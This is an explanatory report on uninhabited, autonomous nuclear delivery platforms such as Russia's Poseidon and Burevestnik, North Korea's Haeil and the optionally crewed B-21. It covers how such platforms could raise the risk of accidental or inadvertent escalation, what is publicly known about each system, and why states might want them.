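# Uninhabited autonomous nuclear delivery platforms and the risk of accidents and miscalculation

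## What an uninhabited nuclear platform is and how wars can escalate by accident

An uninhabited nuclear platform is an aircraft, submarine or other vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon with no person aboard. For most of the nuclear age, bomber and submarine crews have travelled with these weapons, and missile officers have sat at the controls that fire them. Long-endurance drones and robotic submarines make it possible to send the weapons without a crew. Russia's nuclear torpedo Poseidon is the best-known case, and the American B-21 bomber is reportedly designed so that it could also fly without a crew. The worry is that a fault, a hacker or a misunderstanding involving such a machine might start or widen a war that no government had decided to fight.

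A crew provides an additional way to stop a nuclear weapon after the aircraft carrying it has taken off. Commanders can radio a crewed bomber on patrol to turn back, and if the radio fails, the pilots can still turn round, refuse to release the weapon or disable it by hand. A ballistic missile carries nobody, and its guidance system takes it to a target that people chose before launch, so as a rule it can't be stopped once launched. An armed drone on patrol falls between the two. Its operators can in principle call it back, but only through a radio link and software that engineers wrote long before the flight. If these fail, there is nobody on board to intervene.

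### Platforms that come back and weapons that do not

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, divide the hardware into launch platforms and delivery vehicles. A launch platform is the aircraft, submarine, vehicle or silo that releases a nuclear weapon. They describe launch platforms as historically inhabited, including unoccupied missile silos, because they count silos together with the control centres where officers sit. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead on a single trip from the platform to the target.

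Commanders can send out an aircraft or a submarine and bring it back, but launching a missile is already a strike. A government that sends a bomber on patrol still has hours or days to decide whether to attack. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays, counts this as an advantage of uninhabited platforms over missiles, because leaders get more time and may be able to recall the platform, which means ordering it to turn back or disarm while it is under way.

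Horowitz and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from the same fact. Because a recoverable platform can go on patrol, a state may have a live nuclear weapon travelling for long periods, controlled by a radio link and a computer. They write that policymakers who allow this have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to the link and the computer. This is not true of every possible design. If the weapon cannot arm without a coded order from a human commander, the commander still makes the decision. The state hands over only custody, the assurance that nothing happens until the order comes. But losing human custody still matters, because it is most of what a bomber crew provides on an uneventful patrol.

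Some weapons fit neither class well. A loitering delivery vehicle circles or waits after launch until someone authorises it to strike. It does not come back, but it can be launched before anyone has decided to attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an adversary who detects such a launch cannot conclude that an attack is imminent.

A weapon on the seabed raises the same difficulty. Russia has reportedly developed a seabed launcher for Poseidon, which some accounts call a torpedo and others a submarine. Horowitz's solo chapter in Boulanin's volume describes a vehicle that could stay off an enemy's coast indefinitely and seldom, if ever, return to port. The label matters little to the risk of an accident, which depends on whether the weapon is deployed before the decision to use it and whether anyone can recall it.

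### No crew, automatic navigation and automatic decisions

People often use the term "autonomous nuclear weapons" without distinguishing three properties that can occur separately: the vehicle has no crew, software steers and navigates it, and software rather than a person chooses the target or decides to strike.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, has no crew on board but is flown by a pilot on the ground. Horowitz likens the software that helps it take off and land to an airliner's autopilot. A long-range ballistic missile has no pilot even on the ground. After launch, it holds its trajectory and finds its target using inertial sensors, and some designs also check against the stars. Software can also select targets and fire on a ship with a full crew, as it does in Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Frank Sauer, in another chapter of Boulanin's volume,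 notes that navies have used Phalanx for decades. Diplomats and scholars call selecting and engaging targets the critical functions, and they argue about these functions most.

| Vehicle or weapon | Person aboard? | What steers it | What chooses the target and orders fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed nuclear bomber | Yes | Pilots, with an autopilot | People |
| Reaper drone (conventional) | No | A pilot on the ground | People |
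| Ballistic missile in flight | No | Onboard guidance | People, before launch |
| Phalanx gun (conventional) | Yes, the ship's crew | The ship's crew | Software, once the crew switches it on |
| Nuclear-armed drone on patrol | No | Software or a remote pilot | People, over a radio link, unless the state automates this too |

Automatic navigation is not new, since missiles have steered themselves since the early Cold War. According to Boulanin, uninhabited platforms differ from earlier systems mostly in their physical properties, namely their endurance and ability to return, and much less in their degree of autonomy. A remote pilot could fly a nuclear-armed drone, but underwater vehicles have to navigate alone because radio works so badly in seawater.

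A patrolling drone navigates by software for hours or days before anyone has ordered a strike, and its computer has to cope with weather, worn parts and foreign aircraft during that time. A ballistic missile's computer works for roughly half an hour, after leaders have ordered a strike, and follows a path that planners have already calculated.

Software that picked nuclear targets would be a much larger step. Horowitz and colleagues warn that such a weapon could hit the wrong place, even a third country, after leaders deliberately ordered a strike. They found no evidence that Poseidon can pick its own targets. Their argument does not depend on advanced artificial intelligence. They mostly use "autonomous" to mean rule-based software, a structured set of if-then instructions like those airliners have used for decades. Such software is reliable in predictable settings but often performs badly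 in situations its designers did not foresee.

### The demands on nuclear forces

Nuclear surety covers the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, such as codes, guards, and warhead designs that withstand fire and impact. Another measure is having people in physical custody of the weapon, which an uninhabited platform lacks.

Surety can conflict with the demand that nuclear weapons always work when leaders order their use. In *The Limits of Safety*, a study of accidents in the American nuclear force, Scott Sagan (1993) argued that political leaders had asked the impossible of their commanders. They wanted forces that would always strike on order, at any time, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack, but would never have a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. The political scientist Peter Feaver had named this the always-never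 dilemma. Each demand is reasonable, but adding locks to prevent a weapon from firing without orders can also make it more likely to fail when leaders do order its use. Sagan attributed the limits on safety to the nature of organisations rather than to incompetence, and judged that the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

On an uninhabited aircraft, the dilemma becomes a choice about how to program lost-link behaviour, which is what the vehicle does when contact with its operators fails. The obvious setting for a nuclear-armed drone is to fly home. This serves "never" but undermines "always", because an enemy able to jam the link could send the whole force home. If the drone instead continues its patrol, the state keeps its force in the air but cannot recall it until contact is restored.

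The "always" requirement comes from deterrence. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Mutually assured destruction exists when two rivals both have this capability and each knows that the other does, so that attacking would lead to the attacker's own destruction.

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first during a crisis. It can fail even when nobody wants war, because leaders who believe an enemy is about to destroy their missiles have a reason to fire them first. Drones that an enemy could not find or shoot down might reduce that fear. The states that most doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack therefore have the strongest reason to accept the risks of such drones.

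### How wars escalate without anyone choosing it

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because that participant may be the opponent, a state can escalate without thinking it has done so.

Accidental escalation results from an act the state did not intend, whether through malfunction, human error or loss of control over its forces. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

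Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but crosses a threshold without knowing it. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced north through Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and China entered the war. A threshold can remain unclear long after it is crossed. Historians used to think that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing, but Chinese records later suggested that the threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south.

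In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two states against each other. In the standard hypothetical example, a hacker takes over one country's armed drone and uses it to attack another country. Horowitz and colleagues treat this as a worst case and one of the less likely ones.

A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of an adversary's actions, intentions or likely response. The decision itself can be deliberate. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to gain a decisive advantage without provoking a response that would cancel it out, but the United States entered the war far sooner than German leaders had expected.

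*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes several ways errors of this sort can arise with nuclear forces: faulty information, a malfunction in an early-warning system, or a conventional attack that unintentionally damages an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Dual-capable weapons, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, make misjudgement easier. Russia's Iskander missile system is one example, and an adversary who sees an Iskander launch has little evidence of which kind of warhead is coming.

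The categories matter because their remedies differ. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they can't prevent a part from breaking or stop a general from crossing a threshold he doesn't know exists. To prevent inadvertent escalation, RAND recommends telling the adversary where the thresholds are, but concedes that states are reluctant to do so because a threshold often marks a weakness. Reliable design, careful procedures and training help prevent accidents. These remedies can also conflict, since measures that deter an enemy, such as keeping armed drones constantly in the air, may make accidents more likely.

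Real events also mix these types. A government that retaliates because of a false report of an attack is acting deliberately, but in response to an accident. Accidents can widen a war but hardly ever calm one.

### The claim to test

Horowitz and colleagues argue that deploying uninhabited, autonomous nuclear platforms and delivery vehicles "could raise the prospect for accidents and miscalculation". With nobody aboard, control of the weapon depends on communications, which can fail, and software, which can contain bugs that engineers miss and that hackers find. A platform is exposed to these failures throughout its patrol, and during a crisis the adversary has to interpret whatever it does as a result. Horowitz and colleagues also expect well-designed automation to make some nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time, and they leave open whether automation as a whole will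 help or harm nuclear stability.

History gives some reason to doubt that accidents readily start wars. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Horowitz and colleagues themselves know of no accidental war. The bombs that fell on London by mistake in 1940 widened a war that Britain and Germany were already fighting. Anyone who thinks a stray drone would readily start a nuclear exchange has to explain why so many earlier accidents, some involving nuclear weapons, did not start a war.

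However, that record comes almost entirely from forces with people in them, and at some of the worst moments a person prevented escalation. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Petrov was at a warning post, not in a bomber, so the episode is only indirect evidence about drones. But it illustrates the central dispute, which is over how much of the past safety of nuclear weapons came from people placed where they could doubt a machine, and whether a distant operator with an encrypted link can do the same job.

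## The systems built, tested or proposed

No government has announced that it keeps nuclear weapons on patrol without a crew. Russia has come closest with Poseidon. President Vladimir Putin said that in a 2025 test the weapon left a submarine and started its own reactor. Russian experts do not expect it to begin regular duty until shortly before 2030. Russia has also flown Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and North Korea says it has tested an underwater nuclear drone called Haeil. The other candidates are bombers and robotic submarines that could one day carry nuclear weapons without a crew.

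Most of the published figures come from governments that gain by impressing their enemies, or from outsiders working with photographs and videos.

| System | Payload | Range, speed and endurance | Carrier | Status in late 2026 | What is known about its autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon (Russia) | Nuclear; Russia says also conventional. Yield unknown, outside guesses start at about 2 megatons | Reported 10,000 km, officially almost unlimited; 56 to over 100 knots depending on the source; days or weeks under way | Submarines Belgorod and Khabarovsk; reportedly also a seabed container | In testing | Steers itself; AI-guided evasion disputed; no evidence that it picks targets |
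| Burevestnik (Russia) | Nuclear | Russia claims 14,000 km in 15 hours; outside estimate of speed about 925 km/h | Launched from the ground | Preparations for new tests from August; no confirmed new flight | Steers itself; unclear whether operators can redirect it |
| Haeil (North Korea) | Nuclear, by North Korea's account | North Korea claims 1,000 km in 71 hours, about 8 knots | Shore, port or towing ship | Claimed tests in 2023 and 2024; deployment unconfirmed | Claimed tests suggest a preset course |
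| B-21 (United States) | Nuclear and conventional | Intercontinental; exact figures secret | Is itself a launch platform | Flying since 2023, with crews | Reported option to fly without a crew; Air Force prefers a crew for nuclear missions |
| Future bomber (Russia) | Nuclear | None published | Would itself be a launch platform | A general's forecast from 2012, for the 2040s | Unknown |
| Very large underwater vehicles (China) | Nuclear role unknown | None confirmed | Port or ship | Shown in public in 2025 | Unknown |

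### Early attempts to leave the crew behind

Around 1950 the US Air Force planned to deliver its first hydrogen bombs in B-47 jet bombers with nobody aboard, under a project called Brass Ring. Planners expected the bombs to weigh several tonnes and to explode with such force that a crew could not fly clear in time. In one version of the plan, a second B-47 with a crew would have guided the pilotless aircraft part of the way. The Air Force cancelled the project in 1953, by which time it expected a parachute to slow the bomb's fall enough for a crewed bomber to escape.

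Soviet designers also had a very heavy bomb to deliver and considered sending it by sea. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese news site's article relaying reporting by the Russian newspaper Izvestia, traces Poseidon to this idea. In the 1950s, giant thermonuclear torpedoes looked like an alternative to missiles for carrying a heavy warhead to enemy territory. Interest faded as warheads shrank and missiles improved.

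The United States briefly fielded Snark, a pilotless winged missile about the size of a fighter aircraft. It could fly for hours and navigated across the ocean partly by tracking stars. The Air Force declared it operational at a base in Maine in early 1961 and retired it within months, because ballistic missiles could reach the same targets far sooner.

Both superpowers also tried to power aircraft with reactors, which would have removed the fuel limit on flights. According to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), the US Air Force flew a small reactor inside a B-36 bomber in 1955 to measure the crew's radiation exposure. The reactor never powered the engines. The Soviet Union ran similar experiments in a Tu-95 bomber in 1961.

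Project Pluto, an American programme, aimed to build an uncrewed, nuclear-powered supersonic missile that would fly low and carry a nuclear weapon to any point on Earth. In 1964 its engineers ran the reactor at 513 megawatts for five minutes on a railway wagon in Nevada. The government cancelled the project the same year.

Poseidon revives the giant torpedo and Burevestnik the reactor-driven missile, the two most extreme of these designs. The old designs lost out to ballistic missiles, which were faster and simpler. Putin presents Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, which might stop a ballistic missile despite its speed.

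### Poseidon, from a television leak to a reactor test

Poseidon, then called Status-6, became public on 10 November 2015, when the Russian television channel NTV showed a page about the secret "oceanic multi-purpose system" while covering a speech in which Putin attacked American missile defence plans. American intelligence reportedly judged the leak deliberate.

Work on a submarine to carry the weapon began in July 2014, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, an article by Nilsen (2026) in the Norwegian newspaper the Barents Observer. The Pentagon said the first test launch took place on 27 November 2016 from the Sarov, a special-purpose submarine. In early 2018 the Pentagon publicly described the weapon as an "intercontinental, nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered, undersea autonomous torpedo".

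Putin confirmed on 1 March 2018 that the weapon existed, in a speech in which he unveiled several new nuclear systems. A public vote that month named it Poseidon. In February 2019 Putin announced that a key stage of the trials was complete, and the defence ministry released a video of a launch.

In late October 2025 Putin announced another successful test of Poseidon. He said that, for the first time, it had left a submarine on its booster engine and then started its reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time". He gave no distance, speed or duration. If his account is accurate, the test showed that the two forms of propulsion work in sequence, but not that Poseidon can cross an ocean, which is the purpose Russia has given for it since 2018.

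Outside descriptions roughly agree on the weapon's size. Izvestia's experts put it at about 20 metres long and up to 2 metres across, while Nilsen gives a length of 24 metres. He also reports a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, says the range is practically unlimited because only the life of the nuclear fuel restricts it. The difference hardly matters for an attack from Russian waters on either coast of the United States.

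Nobody outside Russia has good evidence about Poseidon's warhead. Putin said in 2018 that the vehicle could carry a conventional payload or "massive nuclear ordnance". He has since said that Poseidon is more powerful than Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile, but he has not published a yield. Outside guesses range from about 2 megatons, over a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, to 100 megatons. Some analysts have suggested, without direct evidence, that the warhead may have a cobalt casing to increase the fallout.

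Russian commentators have also claimed, less plausibly, that a Poseidon strike would cause a tsunami. Dmitry Boltenkov, a military analyst, told Izvestia in October 2026 that the wave would sweep over everything on an enemy's coast. An underwater explosion pushes water out in every direction, so its wave weakens with distance faster than a large natural tsunami, which tends to travel along one path. A multi-megaton blast in a harbour would destroy the port city even without a tsunami.

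### The submarines and the date of first duty

The Belgorod, a rebuilt cruise-missile submarine that serves as a research vessel, has several launchers for Poseidon. Both it and surface ships have taken the weapon into open Arctic waters for tests. The Khabarovsk is the first submarine that Russia designed from the start to carry Poseidon. It shares the hull of the Borei class, Russia's newest ballistic-missile submarines, but is much shorter because it has no section for ballistic missiles. It reportedly has room for six Poseidons.

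The navy first expected the Khabarovsk in 2020, but the shipyard did not hold the launch ceremony until 1 November 2025. According to Russian military blogs cited by Nilsen, the boat first put to sea on 17 August 2026. At that point neither the yard nor Russian state media had published anything about the voyage. The boat will go to the Pacific Fleet, which is building a dedicated facility for Poseidon.

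Construction of a second boat, the Orenburg, began in 2025, and it will probably serve with the Northern Fleet. Russia also plans a third, but outsiders do not know whether work has started. In 2019 a source told the Russian news agency TASS that the navy would acquire more than thirty Poseidons and divide them among four submarines. Three new boats and the Belgorod would make four, carrying 24 Poseidons at six each. The rest could serve as spares or test rounds, or go to another kind of launcher.

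Official and expert statements from 2026 seem to conflict about how ready the Poseidon system is. On 26 July the navy's commander, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, said that the fleet already had a carrier for Poseidon. Three months later Izvestia's experts put first combat duty some time before 2030. Yet *Под шум боя* (Горбунов, 2026), an Izvestia article from the same week, had a subtitle about the navy gaining a new underwater weapon.

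The two statements are consistent if Moiseyev meant the Belgorod. He did not name the boat in the quotation RT published, but the Belgorod had been in the fleet since 2022 and the Khabarovsk had not yet been to sea. He was talking about a submarine that can launch Poseidon, while the experts were estimating when finished weapons would go on duty, which depends on several steps that Russia had not completed by late October 2026.

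Dmitry Kornev, another analyst Izvestia interviewed, expected the Belgorod to run the full test programme before combat units receive the weapon. The Khabarovsk still had to finish trials, and the experts thought it would reach the navy in one or two years. They also expected Russia to build more boats of the type, because it would want at least one always on duty at sea. A single submarine can't provide that because it needs regular time in port for repairs and crew rest.

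The 2030 date is an outside forecast of when routine patrols will begin, and the project has already slipped by more than five years and could slip again. In a crisis, Russia might send the Belgorod out earlier with whatever test weapons it had, though no public evidence shows that any of them carries a live warhead.

### Conflicting speeds

Reports of Poseidon's top speed differ by a factor of about two. The Pentagon estimates about 56 knots (104 km/h), Izvestia's experts gave 60 to 70 knots, and RT claims more than 200 km/h (about 108 knots). Even the lowest figure is well above the submarine speed record of about 45 knots, set by the Soviet K-222. Boltenkov thought that only a few types of torpedo could in theory catch Poseidon, and only with great luck.

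The highest figure, 108 knots, is hard to accept because the power needed to push a body through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Going from 56 to 108 knots takes about seven times as much power, which Poseidon would have to get from a reactor that, according to Putin, is a thousand times smaller than a submarine's.

A vehicle can escape this limit by supercavitation, travelling inside a bubble of gas that keeps most of its surface out of contact with the water. The Russian Shkval torpedo does this over short distances. Some reports have described a supercavitating Poseidon for attacks on aircraft carriers, but observers who studied the published footage saw no equipment for supercavitation. Unless Russia has a second version that it has not shown, a top speed of between 56 and 70 knots is more plausible.

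Russian officials also describe the weapon as very hard to hear, and it cannot be both fast and quiet at the same moment. Published estimates for the sonar of an American Virginia-class submarine show how steeply the noise grows:

| Poseidon's speed | Estimated distance at which the submarine could detect it |
|---|---|
| 37 km/h (20 knots) | 1.7 km |
| 55 km/h (30 knots) | 3 km |
| 74 km/h (40 knots) | 29 km |
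| 93 km/h (50 knots) | 43 km |

A Poseidon would most likely travel slowly most of the way and speed up only for the last few kilometres, leaving an enemy little time to react. At 55 km/h, it would take more than a week to cover 10,000 kilometres. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst who has followed the weapon closely, disputes that it would be particularly quiet. Outsiders cannot settle this without recordings of the weapon, and any navy that has made one has good reason to keep it secret.

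### How autonomous Poseidon is

Poseidon must at least steer itself, since nobody could pilot it by radio under water. According to some descriptions, it uses GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, but the signals do not reach deep water. For most of a journey it would have to rely on inertial sensors, which track its position from its own movements, or on comparing the seabed with a stored map. Both methods are decades old and neither requires artificial intelligence.

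Sources disagree about whether Poseidon can also evade pursuers. Horowitz and colleagues trace the claim to a December 2016 article by Vladimir Tuchkov on the Russian news site Free Press, which suggested that the weapon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces on the way to its target. The Russian government has said little about AI in Poseidon. Sutton doubts the report and expects the operating modes and route planning to be "simple (read *reliable*) and relatively direct".

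Sutton's argument is stronger, although he too has no inside access to the programme. Tuchkov's article appeared more than a year before Russia confirmed that the weapon existed, and no announced test has included an evasion trial. Few weapons could reach a vehicle that can travel a kilometre down at 56 knots or more, so it has little need for complex evasive manoeuvres. Complicated software would also add ways to fail on a voyage when nobody can make repairs.

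The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Engineers could program automatic evasion as an ordinary if-then rule, such as turning away and diving whenever a sensor detects enemy sonar. Sutton's simple design could include such a rule, and a journalist might well call it AI.

The targets that Putin listed for Poseidon in 2018 included aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal sites. Planners can enter a port's position before launch, but a carrier is harder to target because it can move hundreds of kilometres in half a day. To hit one, Poseidon would need either updated information by radio or sensors and software to find the ships itself. A very large warhead would reduce the accuracy required, and ordinary torpedoes have homed in on the noise of ships since the Second World War. But homing over a long distance, among merchant ships and possibly several navies, comes much closer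 to choosing a target. Russia has not demonstrated that Poseidon can do this.

Poseidon may also be able to wait at rest somewhere in the ocean and set off when it receives a signal, which Boltenkov said would make it very hard to find. In the reported seabed version, called Skif, a sealed container holds the weapon on the sea floor for as long as necessary. A Russian designer, Alexander Shalnev, holds a patent on this arrangement. Two ice-capable auxiliary ships, the Zvezdochka and the Akademik Aleksandrov, have taken part in Poseidon tests, and analysts think they could lower and retrieve such containers.

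This evidence does not prove that Skif exists as a working weapon, because navies patent ideas they never build and ships with cranes are useful in any underwater test. If Russia did deploy Skif, it would change Poseidon's role more than any software would. A Poseidon aboard the Khabarovsk stays in a crew's custody until launch, whereas one in a container on the seabed would spend its whole deployment with nobody near it. It would depend on a signal reaching it at the right moment and at no other time.

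### Burevestnik, a missile that can fly all day

Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile driven by air that a small reactor heats. It can therefore stay in the air much longer than an ordinary cruise missile, which runs out of fuel after a few hours. In principle, it could loiter near a target until an order came, though Russia has not said it plans to use the missile this way.

The Burevestnik cruise missile's early test record was poor. According to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), American intelligence and Western analysts counted at least 13 tests by 2019, of which two were partial successes. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that little was known about the missile and that many Western experts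 were sceptical of it.

There is better evidence for the flight of 21 October 2025. The missile took off from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, and Norway confirmed the launch site. It headed north-east and then flew in loops for hours. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, told Putin that it had flown for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres. The defence ministry released no footage of the flight. Putin declared the tests complete and ordered preparations to deploy the missile.

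Calculations by Jake Hecla and R. Scott Kemp at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology give the claim some support. They measured the missile in Russian factory videos by comparing it with objects of known size, such as a desk and a fire extinguisher, and built a three-dimensional model. They calculated that a missile of this shape would have to fly at about three quarters of the speed of sound, or roughly 925 km/h, which is close to the average of 933 km/h implied by Gerasimov's figures.

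So the official account is at least physically consistent. Hecla and Kemp concluded that the engine is almost certainly a turbojet in which air passes directly through the reactor, a design with considerable radiation hazards. If they are right, the flight was the first in which nuclear power kept an aircraft in the air. But their model cannot show that the missile flew for the full 15 hours. Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst who tracks activity at the site, knew of no monitoring network that had detected radioactive material after the tests. The wind may explain that, but without such a detection, the main evidence that the reactor worked is the flight time reported by Moscow.

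Russia seemed ready to fly the Burevestnik again in 2026, although Putin had called the tests complete. On 24 August, Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* that aircraft and ships had taken up positions around Novaya Zemlya. They included both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their data, and an A-50 radar plane. Iversen told The Insider that the same main support aircraft had been present in earlier test seasons. He thought the ships' first trip to their stations was a rehearsal.

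A month later, there was still no public report that the flight had taken place. Washington Examiner's *В США признали* (2026), an opinion article that a Russian site translated on 25 September, described a new series of tests as possible within weeks. No such tests have been confirmed since.

Little is publicly known about the missile's guidance. It must steer itself along a long route, and the loops it flew in October 2025 suggest that it can follow a planned course with many turns. They do not show whether its operators could have changed that course during the flight or ended the flight early. This is the most important missing fact because the missile may spend most of a day in the air before reaching its target.

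### Bombers that could fly without a crew

Unlike the Russian weapons, the American B-21 Raider is meant to return. The stealth bomber will carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, announced the programme in January 2011, and reports have since described the aircraft as "optionally manned", meaning it could also fly without a crew. It first flew in November 2023, with pilots aboard.

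The Air Force has shown no wish to use that option for nuclear missions. Its leaders confirmed in 2013 that the new bomber would have a crew. A planning document on remotely piloted aircraft that year said that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that the service might not consider it even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said of the B-21, "I like the man in the loop", particularly for an aircraft with both nuclear and conventional roles.

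Those statements carry some weight because they came from the people who would have had to run such a force. But they don't legally prevent the Air Force from building one, and a later commander could disagree. Moving from a crewed B-21 to an uncrewed, nuclear-armed one would still be a large step. The Air Force would need a secure radio link, flight software that could handle a long mission, and a replacement for the crew's custody of the weapons, and then it would have to certify all of them for nuclear use.

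Uninhabited aircraft can already fly for much longer than a crew can manage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the longest crewed mission in the B-2 stealth bomber lasted 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have flown for 80. An uninhabited bomber that could refuel in the air might stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine oil or a part failed. However, the aircraft that flew for 80 hours was a light, slow drone, and nobody has shown that a heavy stealth bomber could do the same.

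Russia's uninhabited nuclear bomber is only a forecast. In 2012 a lieutenant general in the Russian air force said that the country could field one in the 2040s. He gave no design, range or payload, and a remark about a bomber three decades away is weak evidence of a programme. The remark is notable mainly because a senior officer raised the possibility in public without the reservations that American generals voiced a few years later.

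### North Korea's Haeil

North Korea announced Haeil ("tsunami") in March 2023. State media called it an underwater nuclear attack drone for destroying ports and naval groups, and said development had begun in 2012. In the first announced test, the drone followed an oval and figure-of-eight course off the east coast for just over 59 hours, at depths of 80 to 150 metres, before a dummy warhead exploded underwater.

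Two more tests followed within weeks. State media said the drone covered 600 kilometres in about 41 hours in the first, and a version called Haeil-2 covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours in the second. Both figures work out at about 14 km/h, or 8 knots, which is believable for a battery-powered vehicle but slow enough for a warship under way to outrun it easily. Haeil could reach South Korean ports and parts of the Japanese coast, but not the American coast.

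South Korea's military judged that North Korea's claims about its Haeil underwater drone were probably exaggerated or fabricated. North Korea announced a test of another version, Haeil-5-23, in January 2024. Photographs and a military parade in 2023 showed that the country had built at least the shell of the drone. The only evidence that it can travel 1,000 kilometres under water and arrive in the right place comes from North Korea itself.

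The warhead is equally uncertain. In March 2023 North Korean state media published pictures of a small warhead called Hwasan-31 and wall charts that appeared to show it fitted to several weapons, including Haeil. The charts show an intention to arm Haeil with this warhead, but not that the warhead works or that any Haeil carries one.

North Korea has released almost nothing about the Haeil drone's software. Engineers can program courses such as ovals and figures of eight before launch, and there is no sign that Haeil chooses its own targets. According to state media, it can start from any coast or port or be towed out to sea by a ship, so it does not need a submarine. Horowitz and colleagues also mention a report that North Korea was considering using aerial drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea. That would be a radiological weapon, which contaminates an area without a nuclear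 explosion.

### China's very large underwater vehicles

China has built some of the world's largest robotic submarines. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed a long, torpedo-shaped vehicle labelled AJX002, which outside analysts estimated to be 18 to 20 metres long. Sutton also reported that year, based on satellite images, that China was testing two much larger vehicles, each about 40 metres long.

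Length is a poor guide to whether an underwater vehicle has a nuclear role. The AJX002 is almost as long as Poseidon, which some commentators took as a hint that China was developing its own nuclear torpedo. But the US Navy's Orca, a robotic submarine for jobs such as laying mines, is about 26 metres long with its payload section and has no nuclear role. Large underwater vehicles can carry mines, sensors or ordinary torpedoes over long distances, and any of these uses would explain the Chinese designs.

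Better evidence would be a reactor, a warhead programme that fits the vehicle, or a base with the guards and storage that nuclear weapons require. Russia's programme produced such signs, including a purpose-built facility for Poseidon on the Pacific coast. No comparable evidence is public for the Chinese vehicles, and Beijing has not assigned them a nuclear mission. Their nuclear role is therefore unknown, as are their range, their speed and how much they can do without human direction.

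## Why a state might want them, and the case that they add stability

A state might put a nuclear weapon on a vehicle with no crew mainly because it fears losing the ability to retaliate. A government that doubts its missiles would survive a surprise attack, or get through the enemy's defences, may accept a strange and risky weapon that seems likely to do either. Uncrewed vehicles can also offer longer flights, lower cost and tighter political control, but these advantages apply mainly to drones and hardly at all to a weapon as expensive as Poseidon.

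### Getting past missile defences

Russian planners fear that American missile defences could block Russia's retaliation after an American first strike. In this scenario, American weapons destroy most of Russia's missiles before launch and kill or cut off the leaders who could order a response. Russia fires whatever is left. The United States has far too few interceptors to stop a full-scale attack, but they might stop the remaining missiles. A US president who knew in advance that the country would be unable to retaliate could threaten Russia with little fear.

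A state might want these weapons because they can avoid missile interceptors. The interceptors are built to hit warheads in space, whereas Russia's Poseidon travels under water and its Burevestnik flies low. Shaikh's *Russia Officially Unveils Two New Nuclear Weapons* (2018), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Putin presented both in March 2018 as able to evade American defences. Leaving out the crew makes such designs practical, since no navy would send people on Poseidon's deep, one-way journey.

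### Surviving a first strike and staying in the air

A bomber parked at a known base is one of the easiest nuclear weapons to destroy. It is much harder to hit in the air, so a state that keeps some bombers flying can be confident that an attack on its bases will not destroy them all. Crew endurance limits how long each flight can last. Horowitz and colleagues give record flight times of 40 hours for a B-2 crew and 80 hours for a drone. At those durations, keeping one aircraft in the air for a week takes at least five crewed flights but only three uninhabited ones.

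In principle, people can stay in the air even longer. The endurance record for a refuelled aircraft dates from 1958, when a crew kept a Cessna 172, a small propeller plane, flying for 64 days. But no air force would want a crew that tired to carry out a nuclear strike. An autopilot does not tire, though longer flights leave more time for something to go wrong.

A drone could also wait closer to its targets than a crewed bomber could for the same length of time. If it could evade air defences there, the state could retaliate quickly even after losing its airfields. The gain is smaller under water because crewed nuclear submarines can already stay hidden for months.

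### Signals, money and mistrust at home

During a crisis, a leader may want to show an enemy that a threat is serious without carrying it out. Missiles in silos are bad for this because they look the same until they launch. Bombers work better because the enemy can watch them take off, and watch them go home when the crisis eases. A nuclear-armed drone could keep up this display for days. However, the missing crew might weaken the signal. A government that sends pilots shows it will risk their lives over the dispute, and an enemy may be more willing to shoot down an aircraft with no one aboard.

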